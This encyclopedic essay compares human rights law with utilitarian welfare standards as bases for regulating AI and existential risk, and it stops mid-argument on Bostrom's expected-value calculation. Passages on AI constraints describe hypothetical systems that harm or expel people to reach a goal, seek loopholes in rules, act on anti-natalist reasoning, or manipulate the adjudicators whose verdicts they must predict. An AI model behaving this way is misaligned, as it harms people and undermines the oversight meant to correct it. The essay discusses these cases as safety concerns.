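# Human rights or utilitarian standards as the basis of legitimate regulation of AI and existential risk

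## Legitimacy, human rights, utilitarianism and existential risk

Moral philosophy and international law both address the legitimate regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and existential risk. The central dispute is over what justifies the rules that governments make about powerful technologies, above all those that might threaten humanity's survival. One camp says these rules should rest first on human rights that are legally binding, not purely moral claims. States must honour such rights under treaties or customary international law (the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation). The other camp says the rules should rest on whatever produces the most welfare. The German jurist Silja Vöneky (also spelled Voeneky) set out the human rights position in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018).

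Suppose a government must decide whether to ban a company from training an AI model more capable than any that exists. A human rights lawyer would start with the people whose rights the ban affects. The ban limits the researchers' freedom of research, which international law protects as part of freedom of expression, so the government needs a reason strong enough to justify the limit. The lawyer would also ask whether the state has a duty to protect its population from what the model might do. A utilitarian would compare the possible outcomes with and without the ban, including medicines that arrive late or never as well as disasters avoided, and choose the option with the better expected total. Both might support the ban, but only the utilitarian would hold that a large enough gain to other people always justifies lifting it.

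This question is practical in late 2026 because governments are debating whether they should have the power to stop the training of the most capable models. Most governments already have human rights duties. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties to the main treaty on civil and political rights. Yet the debate on existential risk developed largely among scientists and ethicists. In *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, Voeneky (2015) found hardly any legal arguments in that debate and warned that utilitarian reasoning, which converts easily into cost-benefit analysis, might become the main basis for new rules by default.

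### Legitimacy

A rule is legitimate when its makers can justify it to those it binds. Social scientists often use the word descriptively instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of its rule. An opinion poll can measure legitimacy in this sense. The normative concept concerns whether the belief is warranted. Voeneky and Neuman, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, distinguish "factual acceptance" from "justified acceptability". A very popular ban on AI training could still lack justification, for instance if it applied only to researchers of one nationality, while an unpopular ban could be fully justified.

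Legitimacy also differs from legality. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, distinguishes legal legitimacy, which lawyers often equate with valid enactment, from moral and social legitimacy. Thomas recalls that when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without authorisation from the UN Security Council, an independent commission judged the intervention "illegal but legitimate". Such verdicts make some international lawyers suspicious of the term. James Crawford and Martti Koskenniemi complained that it is vague and lets speakers substitute their own moral intuitions for law. Thomas accepts that people misuse the term but thinks it is needed to compare theories. For example, neither a theory of democracy nor a theory of justice is enough on its own to ask whether a government gains more legitimacy from democratic procedure or from just results.

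The American political philosopher John Rawls treated legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice. In his view, a law can fall short of full justice and still bind those who live under it. A regulator defending the legitimacy of a limit on AI training therefore does not have to show that it is the best possible limit.

Procedural legitimacy depends on how a rule came about, for example through an elected parliament that heard the people affected, while substantive legitimacy depends on the rule's content and effects. Pure proceduralists argue that people will always disagree about which outcomes are good, so only a fair procedure can settle what binds them all. The philosopher David Estlund objected that a coin toss is also fair but gives a law little authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of democracy reply that voting publicly treats citizens as equals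 in a way that a coin toss does not. Many philosophers combine procedural and substantive conditions.

Human rights and total welfare are both mainly substantive standards, but human rights law also includes a right to take part in public affairs. A rule that a government imposes without any democratic process is therefore open to objection on human rights grounds even if its content is sound. A utilitarian values democratic procedure to the extent that it leads to better results. This difference matters most in an emergency. The philosophers Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have both asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. They had climate change and pandemics in mind. The condition about evidence would be much harder to meet for AI.

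### Human rights as law

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 as a political proclamation, not a treaty. Christian Tomuschat's 2008 introductory note, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, recounts that governments agreed from the outset to turn it into binding law, which took until 16 December 1966. The result was two treaties instead of one. Western states had argued that civil and political rights require strict and immediate respect, whereas economic and social rights are closer to goals that a state works towards. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects rights including life, privacy, free expression and freedom from torture. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers areas including work, health and education, and had 173 parties in April 2026. Few states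 remain outside the covenants, but Tomuschat noted in 2008 that the United States had stayed out of the economic and social covenant and that China had not ratified the civil and political one.

There are also regional treaties, notably the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, the American Convention on Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The European treaty has a court whose judgments bind the states concerned. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the civil and political covenant. It examines reports from states, gives its views on individual complaints and publishes "general comments" on what the covenant means. Unlike the European court's judgments, its conclusions and comments are not binding, although states are supposed to take them up in good faith.

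The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) explains that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives states two kinds of duty. The duty to respect is negative, meaning that the state's own officials must not violate rights. The duty to protect, also called a positive obligation, requires the state to prevent harm to rights by others, including private companies. A government can therefore breach the covenant by failing to take appropriate measures or to exercise due diligence against harm that private persons cause. Human rights law reaches AI developers through this second duty. The covenant binds states, so a company whose product kills people does not breach it, but a government that neglected to regulate the company may. The General Comment adds that the covenant's rights belong to individuals, apart from the right of peoples to self-determination.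 The rights-holders in a disaster are therefore the individual people it would kill, rather than humanity as a whole.

Some rights are absolute. A government may not torture a prisoner even to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Most rights are qualified, meaning that a government may limit them for a legitimate aim. Freedom of expression, which includes freedom of research, is one of these. The right to life does not fit neatly into either category. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids only arbitrary killing, so a police officer may sometimes lawfully shoot an attacker. But a government may not suspend this right even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, when it may suspend many others.

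Lawyers use the proportionality test to decide whether a limit on a qualified right is lawful. The limit must have a basis in law and pass four steps. For example, a city might ban all street demonstrations for two months during an epidemic.

1. The limit must serve a legitimate aim. Protecting public health is one.
2. It must be suitable, that is, capable of advancing the aim. Fewer crowds mean fewer infections, so the ban passes.
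3. It must be necessary, in the sense that no milder measure would do as well. If smaller gatherings with distance between people would prevent as many infections, the ban fails here.
4. It must not cost more than it protects. Even if nothing milder works, a ban that prevents a handful of mild infections while silencing all protest before an election is out of proportion.

Courts do strike down laws in this way. In *Norris v. Ireland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the Irish government's argument that criminalising sex between men was necessary to protect public morals, because it found no pressing social need for such a serious intrusion into private life.

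The fourth step closely resembles weighing costs against benefits, but human rights law still differs from utilitarianism, partly in its burden of proof. The state must demonstrate that a restriction is necessary, and the person whose right it restricts does not have to show that the freedom is beneficial. Human rights law also protects the essence of a right, which no restriction may impair however much it might achieve, according to the UN Human Rights Committee. A utilitarian standard based on total welfare doesn't have this protection built in.

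### Utilitarianism, expected value and cost-benefit analysis

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Jeremy Bentham, its founder in English philosophy, rejected the idea that a social contract creates political authority and proposed that a law is legitimate if it contributes to the happiness of the citizens. It soon became obvious that this standard could justify suppressing a few people's liberties for the benefit of the rest. John Stuart Mill tried to solve this problem within utilitarianism by arguing that people need freedom to develop, and that government should restrict it only to prevent harm to others.

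Rawls and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that this rescues utilitarianism as an account of legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they objected that a calculation of total happiness will convince those who gain from it but not those who lose. This is a serious problem if legitimacy means that a rule can be justified to everyone it binds. A utilitarian can reply that the losers' welfare counted fully in the total. That shows their welfare was not neglected, but it may not explain to them why they should bear the loss.

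Since nobody knows in advance what a rule will do, utilitarians usually work with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful training run for the AI model discussed earlier would add 100 units of welfare, a catastrophe would destroy 1,000,000 units, and a ban would change nothing. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected value of permitting the run is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about −900, and the government should forbid it. If the probability is one in a hundred thousand, the expected value is about +90, and the government should allow it. The answer changes at a probability of roughly one in ten thousand. A very unlikely outcome can therefore determine whether the run should be allowed if it is bad enough, and a small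 change in a probability that is hard to estimate can reverse the answer.

Regulators seldom measure welfare directly. In cost-benefit analysis, they add up what people would be willing to pay for a rule's benefits and compare the total with its costs. They value reductions in the risk of death the same way. If each of 10,000 residents would pay $500 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the group would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. That amount is called the value of a statistical life, and regulators count it for each death a rule is expected to prevent. It is a price for small reductions in risk across many people and is not meant to measure the worth of a particular person.

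Willingness to pay is only a proxy for welfare, because it depends on how much money people have. Suppose a rule gives a rich woman a convenience for which she would pay $1,000 and takes from a poor man something he would pay $600 to keep. The rule passes a cost-benefit test with a net benefit of $400. But the rich woman may hardly notice the convenience, while $600 may be most of what the poor man has to spend in a month. If so, total welfare has fallen. Economists can correct for this by giving extra weight to gains and losses among the poor. An objection to cost-benefit analysis is therefore not automatically an objection to utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can reject the same rule for lowering total welfare. Cost-benefit analysis and utilitarianism are both welfare-maximising standards, in that a regulation's merit depends on its total effect on welfare or on a proxy for it.

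### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk, which Voeneky quotes from *Superintelligence* (2014). An existential risk threatens either to extinguish intelligent life that originated on Earth or to "permanently and drastically destroy its potential for future desirable development". The second part of the definition covers disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population stayed at eight billion. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered. Writers on the subject call that a global catastrophic risk. Voeneky's examples all come from science and technology: experiments that make viruses more dangerous, large-scale interventions in the climate, and AI.

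Voeneky objects that "desirable development" is too vague to use as a legal category. Such a category has to sort risks rationally so that like cases are treated alike, and two officials with different ideas of a desirable future would sort them differently. The phrase also leaves the dispute about standards unresolved. A utilitarian will read "desirable" as rich in welfare, while someone who starts from human rights will more likely think of a future in which people are free and secure, and may not regard a smaller or poorer one as a catastrophe.

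Vöneky's research group at the University of Freiburg avoids the difficulty by defining existential risk more narrowly, as a risk that threatens the extinction of all human beings on Earth. This definition is much easier to apply, but it leaves out the permanent dictatorship. The two definitions also differ on a case that matters for AI, in which intelligent machines outlive humanity and flourish. Bostrom's wording would not clearly count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life of earthly origin would continue, but the Freiburg definition clearly would. A common compromise is to define existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This keeps the focus on human beings but remains somewhat vague.

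## The case for legally binding human rights as the primary standard

Vöneky begins by conceding that no moral theory is clearly superior to its rivals. She classes human rights as a deontological standard, on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, and she accepts that utilitarianism also has reasonable grounds. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, she holds that people judge a theory by its coherence, consistency and relevance, and that these criteria already presuppose values. Nobody can therefore choose between theories from a neutral position, so Vöneky asks which one best suits the regulation of powerful technologies whose effects cross borders.

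She argues that legally binding human rights should be the primary standard. She developed this view for existential risks in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* and extended it to AI in general in 2020.

### Vöneky's reasons

Most states have accepted human rights by treaty, and some rights, including the right to life, also bind states through customary law. The United States, home to many leading AI developers, has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A government that wants other countries to restrict dangerous research can therefore appeal to commitments those countries have made, without first persuading them to accept a moral theory.

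Courts can also apply human rights. In many countries, a researcher who thinks a ban is excessive can challenge it, and a resident who thinks the state has failed to protect her can bring a claim. Some statutes let courts check a regulator's cost-benefit analysis, but no international court has the job of deciding whether a government has maximised welfare.

For Vöneky, it matters even more that human rights name the values at stake. Most disputes over AI research set freedom of research against life, health, privacy and protection from discrimination, each of which can justify a proportionate limit on research. How strict the limit may be depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Regulators therefore still have to compare risks and benefits as far as they can, but within the proportionality test. Vöneky doubts that they can rank policies by total benefit, because many of AI's risks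 and benefits cannot be quantified.

A human rights standard can give grounds for criticizing existing law. Vöneky noted in 2020 that the European Union requires a permit before a company may sell a new medicine, but only a consultation procedure for certain high-risk medical devices. She sees no convincing reason for this difference if a device that acts on the brain threatens a patient's health as much as a new drug does. She would likewise sort AI systems by their possible effect on rights, and considers the usual division between narrow and general AI only a useful starting point.

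Human rights also require governments to act. Under the duty to protect, a state has wide discretion over how it protects people's lives and health, but its measures must not be ineffective. Rachovitsa (2025), in *AI and Human Rights*, examines such obligations across the life cycle of AI systems. The duty to protect is also a weak point in Vöneky's case, as she acknowledges, because the United States told the UN Human Rights Committee in 2017 that it did not accept a duty under the covenant's right to life to protect people from private interference.

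Vöneky's last reason is that human rights give people a say in decisions that affect them. For international recommendations on AI, she suggested three separate groups: experts with no financial links to companies, experts who work for companies, and members of civil society. Governments could then compare the groups' proposals and choose or combine the most convincing. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who research existential risk, take a similar view in *Democratising Risk*, calling for their field to make its policy recommendations more democratic. Vöneky also hopes to rebut scientists who say that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". If almost every state has signed a list of rights, humanity has at least partly defined what it wants.

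Vöneky accepts other ethical approaches as far as they are compatible with human rights, and rejects only the view that utilitarian standards should come first. Her model is UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, which she describes as combining international human rights with bioethical principles that have a utilitarian basis. She proposes a similar declaration for AI, which would adopt principles such as fairness and transparency where they fit with human rights and make them more specific.

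Vöneky's concession narrows the dispute. Suppose two licensing schemes for AI both respect everyone's rights, but one would bring useful medicines to patients sooner. She has no reason to object if a regulator chooses that scheme because it produces more welfare. She and a strict utilitarian disagree when producing the most welfare requires violating a right, for example by secretly testing a risky medical AI on patients who never agreed to it.

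### From existing law to legitimacy

Vöneky thinks the standards behind a legitimate regulation must be justifiable on grounds beyond the law, so legality alone is not enough. She also requires them to be coherent with international law, but only insofar as that law reflects justified moral values. So even when many states have joined a treaty, someone must show that its values are justified before concluding that it should guide AI policy.

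In a brief argument, Vöneky describes human rights as universal values rooted in moral debate, but she has already granted that utilitarianism is reasonable too. She seems to rely on the law to choose between two morally defensible standards, because states have committed themselves to human rights and a government that switched to utilitarianism would be breaking its word.

The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch, who contributed to the same volume as Vöneky, gives some support to this reasoning. According to Voeneky and Neuman, Hinsch argues that people who reasonably disagree about basic justice can still have indirect moral reasons to accept an established norm, such as meeting other people's justified expectations or keeping a peaceful system of cooperation stable. But he adds that the process that created the norm must have authority, and for constitutional rights he has democratic lawmaking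 in mind. Many of the governments that ratified the human rights treaties were not democracies, so the treaties meet this condition only in part.

Such a tie-breaker also favours whatever the law happens to contain. In a country whose statutes require regulators to maximise net benefits, a utilitarian could appeal to existing law in the same way. Vöneky could reply that a state may not use its domestic law to excuse the breach of a treaty. This is correct, but it shows only that human rights have priority as law. She also needs a moral reason why they have priority as a standard of legitimacy. The best candidate is probably that a legitimate rule must be justifiable to everyone it binds. Rights guarantee something to each person, including those who would lose from a policy with large net benefits.

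Gerald Neuman, Vöneky's co-editor, doubts that human rights law as a whole can set the standard for whether a government is fully legitimate in the international system. He argues that the nine core global treaties are too detailed and ambitious for this purpose, and that at present only a thin set of very basic norms serves it. Vöneky is judging regulations rather than governments, and a legitimate government can still make an unjustified rule. But Neuman's argument suggests that some rights are much safer foundations for regulation than others. A limit on AI training that aims to protect life would be harder to challenge than one that rests on a disputed reading of a less basic right.

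### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), the AI researcher Ondrej Bajgar and the legal scholar Jan Horenovsky avoid the problem of moral justification by making no moral case for human rights. They look for principles general enough to cover situations no legislator foresaw and acceptable enough for countries to make them binding. Detailed rules tend to be too narrow, because a law against one harmful use of AI doesn't cover a use that nobody has yet imagined.

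Many AI safety researchers have instead proposed teaching AI systems "human values". This standard is general, but a regulator who required it would have to say whose values count. People disagree about religion, sex, wealth and the treatment of animals, within countries as well as between them, and philosophers struggle even to define what a person's values are. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore prefer human rights, a minimum that most of the world already protects.

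Bajgar and Horenovsky draw on Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same basic protections for different reasons. A Muslim may believe that murder breaks God's law, a Kantian that it treats a person as a mere means, and a utilitarian that nobody can be happy without security. All three can support a law against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a related idea, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a result without settling its philosophical basis. Bajgar and Horenovsky observe that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent. Criminal law did so for centuries before anyone spoke of human rights.

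The proposal covers only negative rights, such as the rights not to be killed or tortured, for two reasons. Governments disagree more about economic and social rights, and positive rights make poor requirements for machines. Every AI system can refrain from injuring people, but it would be absurd to oblige every system to provide health care or a pension. Some positive rights do imply negative duties that might apply to AI systems. For example, a system that has no duty to treat the sick should still not block their way to a hospital.

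Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to agree, since no ruler wants machines attacking people in the streets. This is plausible, but their agreement may fall short of what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, which each party supports on moral grounds. He contrasted this with a truce that each party keeps only while it is useful. A government that wants protection from runaway machines but also wants to go on imprisoning its critics has joined a truce. A treaty could work on those terms, but it would be weaker evidence of legitimacy, because governments may be willing to sign terms they cannot justify to the people they rule.

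The agreement is also narrower than Vöneky needs. Her argument relies on the state's duty to protect people from private companies, and the United States has disputed that duty for the right to life. Bajgar and Horenovsky would avoid this problem with new law. Their *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) proposes that the producers of autonomous AI systems should have a direct legal obligation to prevent violations of the negative rights listed in a convention, and should be liable if they fail. More specific regulations would still handle most cases, and the general obligation would cover the gaps. But one of the main advantages of Vöneky's position is that the law already exists, and this proposal gives that up. Kriebitz and Corrigan's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) also presents the case for new law, in the form of a comprehensive framework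 on AI and human rights under international law.

A utilitarian may object that a minimum of negative rights would leave much of the good AI could do undone. An AI system could respect all of these rights and do little good, or could pass up a large benefit because pursuing it would violate one right. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that merely avoiding violations is far from using AI well. They doubt, however, that the constraints would prevent much good, because few acceptable moral theories recommend a future full of rights violations. The constraints would also bind systems whose owners do not care about total welfare, which a utilitarian should count as a benefit.

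### Whether rights are too abstract to guide anyone

The political theorist Richard Bellamy wrote in 2007 that charters of rights are "phrased at a high level of abstraction in order to promote agreement". People still dispute what the rights cover, who holds them and how they interact, even for wrongs as obvious as murder. Two governments may both endorse the right to life while one permits assisted dying and the other punishes it as homicide. This seriously challenges an argument from consensus, because a charter's signatories may have agreed on less than its wording suggests.

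Bajgar and Horenovsky quote Bellamy and accept the point about wording. They respond by defining an action as compliant with human rights if a designated body of adjudicators, such as a court, would rule that it is. Suppose a video service's AI has learned that users who believe conspiracy theories are more predictable, and steers people towards conspiracy videos to get more clicks. To reach the required yes-or-no ruling, the adjudicators would ask which rights are relevant, perhaps freedom of thought, whether the steering interferes with them, and if so, whether the interference has a legally permissible justification.

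Under this proposal, national courts would hear most cases. A specialised international agency could settle disputes between states, give opinions on new questions and leave some room for cultural differences. As decisions accumulated, the meaning of the convention's general wording would become more definite, as has happened with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Courts do make abstract rights usable in this way. However, Bellamy's book defends democratic politics against the view that judges should have the last word on rights, so he would hardly welcome this solution. Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise that adjudicators might start making policy, and they propose checks and balances to limit this risk. Their approach would also require governments to agree on more than the text of a convention, because a state that signs one accepts decisions it cannot foresee. Governments may find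 it harder to agree on who should make those decisions than to agree that murder is wrong.

The abstractness of fundamental rights creates problems long before a case reaches court. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) studied how risk regulation uses these rights, with the European Union's AI Act as the most prominent example. They found that the rights are ambiguous whenever someone must select, interpret, specify or operationalise them. For instance, an engineer assessing a risk to human dignity must first decide what would count as damage to it.

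Voluntary ethical guidelines are usually vaguer still. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* argues that words like "fairness" have little fixed meaning and are understood differently across cultures, whereas human rights law has defined tests and remedies. This is a good reason to prefer human rights to a company's list of principles. It is less decisive against utilitarianism, which at least offers a single quantity to compare, welfare, although utilitarians disagree about whether that consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else.

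### Rights as limits on AI systems

Bajgar and Horenovsky want the same rights built into AI systems as constraints. Their example is a household robot whose goal is to keep a house clean, which it could do effectively by getting rid of the people who live there. The robot therefore needs limits, which should take precedence over its goal whenever the two conflict. Owners could give their machines different goals, but every machine would be subject to the same minimum limits.

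Before acting, the system would predict whether the adjudicators would judge its plan a violation, and it would drop or change the plan if the risk was too high. It could learn to predict their verdicts from human feedback, statutes and court decisions, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky gave the video example to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and it identified a violation of freedom of thought. They did not consider the model reliable, but the test showed that a machine could approach compliance with rights as something to learn from examples.

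A limit is useless if a large enough reward can outweigh it, so the design must prevent this. It must also give the system no incentive to look for loopholes. If its makers only forbid the cleaning robot to lock the residents out, it may turn off the heating until they leave. This is another reason Bajgar and Horenovsky prefer broad rights to lists of banned actions. A robot that has learned what security of the person means should recognise that driving residents out by turning off the heating is no better than locking them out.

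The philosopher William D'Alessandro doubts that good moral rules would make an AI system safe. D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, defines a morally aligned system as one whose behaviour is guided by plausible moral rules, and a safe system as one that does not unduly harm or endanger people. He argues that a system can be either without being the other. His most striking example comes from anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. Some philosophers derive it from rights:

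1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without that person's consent.
2. Everyone who is born will suffer serious harm, and nobody can consent to being born.
3. Having a child therefore wrongs the child, whereas remaining childless wrongs nobody, because people who never exist have no rights.

Most people who followed this argument to its conclusion would decide that a premise must be false, but an AI system might act on the conclusion. Suppose the system predicts that humans will use it to settle other galaxies and create at least 10²³ new people. If its goal is to minimise the rights violations it commits over its lifetime, it might kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid taking part in far more births. If it may not violate any rights in pursuing that goal, it could try to persuade humanity to stop having children.

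Adding an absolute ban on harm does not easily solve the problem. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system that followed the ban strictly could do almost nothing. Its designers could allow actions below some level of risk, but the system would still need a way to choose when every option is above that level. For example, a system that must choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction needs to rank extinction as worse.

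These arguments are strong against giving a machine a moral theory and letting it draw its own conclusions. They have less force against Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, in which the system would predict the verdicts of human adjudicators. No human rights court regards having a child as a violation of the child's rights, and any of them would condemn mass killing or forced sterilisation. The system would also grade violations by severity, so it could distinguish a thousand deaths from extinction. D'Alessandro himself allows that theories centred on self-ownership and freedom from interference, which resemble a scheme of negative rights, may avoid some of the problems. He worries that such theories might protect a hobbyist who engineers deadly viruses in a garage. Human rights law avoids this problem because freedom of research is a qualified right.

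Persuasion is harder to deal with, because a very persuasive AI system might talk humanity into dying out without violating any right that most countries now recognise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a right to mental security, including a right not to be lied to by AI systems, but honest persuasion would not violate it. A system that needs favourable verdicts also has a motive to manipulate the people who give them, which Bajgar and Horenovsky call one of the main open challenges for their proposal. They suggest that later panels, with better AI tools, should be able to revise earlier judgments and penalise deception that comes to light, though a capable system might try to influence those panels too.

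D'Alessandro concludes that safety should take priority over moral alignment when the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Extinction is irreversible, and nobody can be nearly certain that a system has the right moral rules and applies them correctly. This does not favour utilitarianism, since a machine that maximised expected welfare would also sacrifice human lives whenever its calculations supported doing so. It is compatible with human rights as a standard for legislation, because a parliament that justifies its AI laws by the right to life can still require shutdown mechanisms or limits on what a system can do. These can protect people even if the system's moral reasoning goes wrong.

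## The case for maximising welfare

A utilitarian can accept almost everything that human rights law protects. Torture, censorship and arbitrary imprisonment make people miserable, so a government that wanted to maximise welfare would normally forbid them too. For a utilitarian, however, rights matter only because they usually make people's lives better.

### Why officials should maximise welfare

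Utilitarianism has a poor reputation as a guide to private life. A mother who calculated whether her own child or a stranger's would benefit more from dinner would seem cold, or worse. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) concedes much of this but argues that being impersonal and calculating are virtues in a public official, and that citizens want officials to be both. A civil servant who used a disaster relief programme to feed her own children first would be abusing her position. On the need for calculation, Goodin cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's judgement that the worst thing about the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956 was that the two governments acted without thinking.

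Some writers use human rights to mark options that a politician should not even consider. Goodin is wary of this, because officials who refuse to think about terrible outcomes make those outcomes more likely.

Utilitarianism's claim to legitimacy begins with equality. In Bentham's phrase, each person counts for one and nobody for more than one, so a minister's broken leg matters as much as a cleaner's. Goodin adds that counting people equally tends to produce fairly egalitarian policies, because money usually does more for the poor than for the rich.

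Utilitarians also claim to make trade-offs openly. A regulator who applies their standard has to state who gains, who loses and by how much, so opponents can dispute particular figures. The last step of the proportionality test also weighs gains against losses, but judges have no common unit for comparing them. Goodin admits that comparisons of different people's welfare will be rough. He recommends comparing basic interests, such as health and resources, which vary less from person to person than pleasures do. He would leave the remaining uncertainty to democratic debate.

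Officials have to act on aggregates because they seldom know how a policy will affect particular people. Goodin gives the example of a compulsory seat belt law. Belts will trap a few people who would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car, but nobody can predict who. Legislators know only that belts will save far more people than they kill.

A familiar objection to utilitarianism is that it would justify sacrificing an innocent person if the majority benefited enough, for instance by hanging a suspect to calm a mob. Goodin replies that governments act through general policies, which sooner or later become public. If people learned that the state hangs innocents when convenient, everyone would fear being next, and that fear would outweigh the gains. A utilitarian government would therefore adopt rules much like those that defenders of rights want.

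This reply works best for situations that recur. A government facing an existential risk may have to make a single decision, perhaps in secret, with billions of lives at stake. Public fear would be a small harm by comparison, so utilitarian reasoning could support detaining researchers without trial if nothing else would stop a lethal experiment. Officials would also lack the kind of statistics they have on the effects of seat belts, since humanity has never gone extinct.

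Rawls and Waldron objected that a larger total of welfare gives those who lose under a rule no reason to accept it. Christopher Freiman, in *Utilitarianism and Public Justification*, responds that liberals who want rules to be justifiable to everyone must also allow extensive trade-offs between people, or else reject policies that seem clearly right. A new motorway, for example, will kill some people and save many others a little time. But everyone who drives on it shares both the benefit and the small risk. It is harder to justify a policy that imposes a heavy loss on particular people.

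### The argument that other standards can leave everyone worse off

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001) go further in *Fairness versus Welfare*, arguing that legal policy should depend only on its effects on people's welfare. In their view, fairness should have no independent weight, so it should not matter in itself whether wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve. Part of their case is a mathematical proof that uses the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, society should prefer it too.

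Suppose a regulator values privacy for its own sake, over and above its effects on welfare. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Take two policies on medical AI, A and B, that leave every person exactly as well off. Under A, developers ask patients before using their records. Under B, they do not. The regulator ranks A higher.
2. Change B so that everyone also receives a small sum of money. Everyone is now better off under B than under A.
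3. If the sum is small enough, the regulator still ranks A higher. Otherwise privacy would count for less than any amount of money, however tiny.
4. The regulator therefore prefers a policy that makes every single person worse off.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that this does not establish all that theorists usually mean by a welfare-only standard, because two societies could each consider only welfare and still use different formulas for combining it. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, agreed but considered this irrelevant, because ideas such as fairness and desert are supposed to affect decisions within a single society, where the proof applies.

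The proof is valid, but hardly any real regulation makes everyone worse off. A ban on AI training has winners and losers, and the Pareto principle does not rank such cases. The proof also does not require anyone to maximise total welfare. A government that gave extra weight to the welfare of the worst off would still satisfy the Pareto principle, and Kaplow and Shavell make an exception for concern about the distribution of income.

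A defender of rights can also reply that if every patient prefers B, every patient can consent to it, and using someone's records with consent does not violate privacy. This reply applies only to rights that people can waive, and human rights law does not let anyone waive the right not to be enslaved.

### Eric Posner's case for welfare treaties

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wants international law to aim directly at welfare. In *Human Welfare, Not Human Rights*, Posner (2008) imagines replacing the US State Department's annual reports on human rights abuses with a list of "low-welfare" states. A country might be listed because its government tortures dissidents, is corrupt, handles natural disasters badly or does not enforce contracts. Treaties would oblige governments to maintain a certain level of welfare, or even to maximise it. Rights would not bind a government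 when they prevented it from raising welfare.

Posner argues that people who disagree about rights nearly all agree that governments should make their populations better off. He finds existing human rights treaties too rigid, because they bar governments from restricting political rights to improve overall well-being, and too vague, because they do not specify how a government with a limited budget should divide it between, say, courts and clinics. A welfare treaty would name a quantity to maximise and ways to verify progress. Posner also objects that human rights policy isolates the worst governments while development policy sends aid to the poorest countries, which often have those same governments. He cites studies that found little improvement after governments ratified human rights treaties.

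In *Twilight of human rights law*, Posner later gave the example of migrant workers, who can earn five or ten times as much abroad as at home. If a rich country has to give them generous rights, it may decide not to admit them, which harms the workers and the families who depend on their earnings. The American legal scholar John McGinnis had already argued in *The Limits of International Law in Protecting Dignity* (2003) that trade agreements will do more than human rights treaties for the dignity of the world's poor, because they increase wealth.

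Even if almost everyone agrees that welfare matters, they may not want it to override rights. Many people who want their government to reduce poverty would still object if it jailed its critics to do so. A ruler who is allowed to trade political rights for prosperity also has a motive to exaggerate the prosperity. Posner (2006), in *International Law*, himself lists imperfect government among the constraints on a welfare-based international law.

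Existential risk would be difficult to address through a welfare treaty. Income, literacy and life expectancy are relatively easy to verify, but they measure what has already happened, so a country racing to build a dangerous AI system might score very well on them until a disaster happened.

### Bostrom's expected-value argument

Many utilitarians count the welfare of future people equally with that of people alive now, which makes extinction far worse than any other disaster. The best-known calculation of how many future lives are at stake is in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom assumes that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about 100 years, the future could contain 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives.

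Suppose a policy reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million. Its expected value is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million lives. Among the roughly eight billion people alive now, the same reduction in the risk of extinction would save only about 80 expected lives. Almost all the value in Bostrom's calculation therefore comes from people who do not yet exist.

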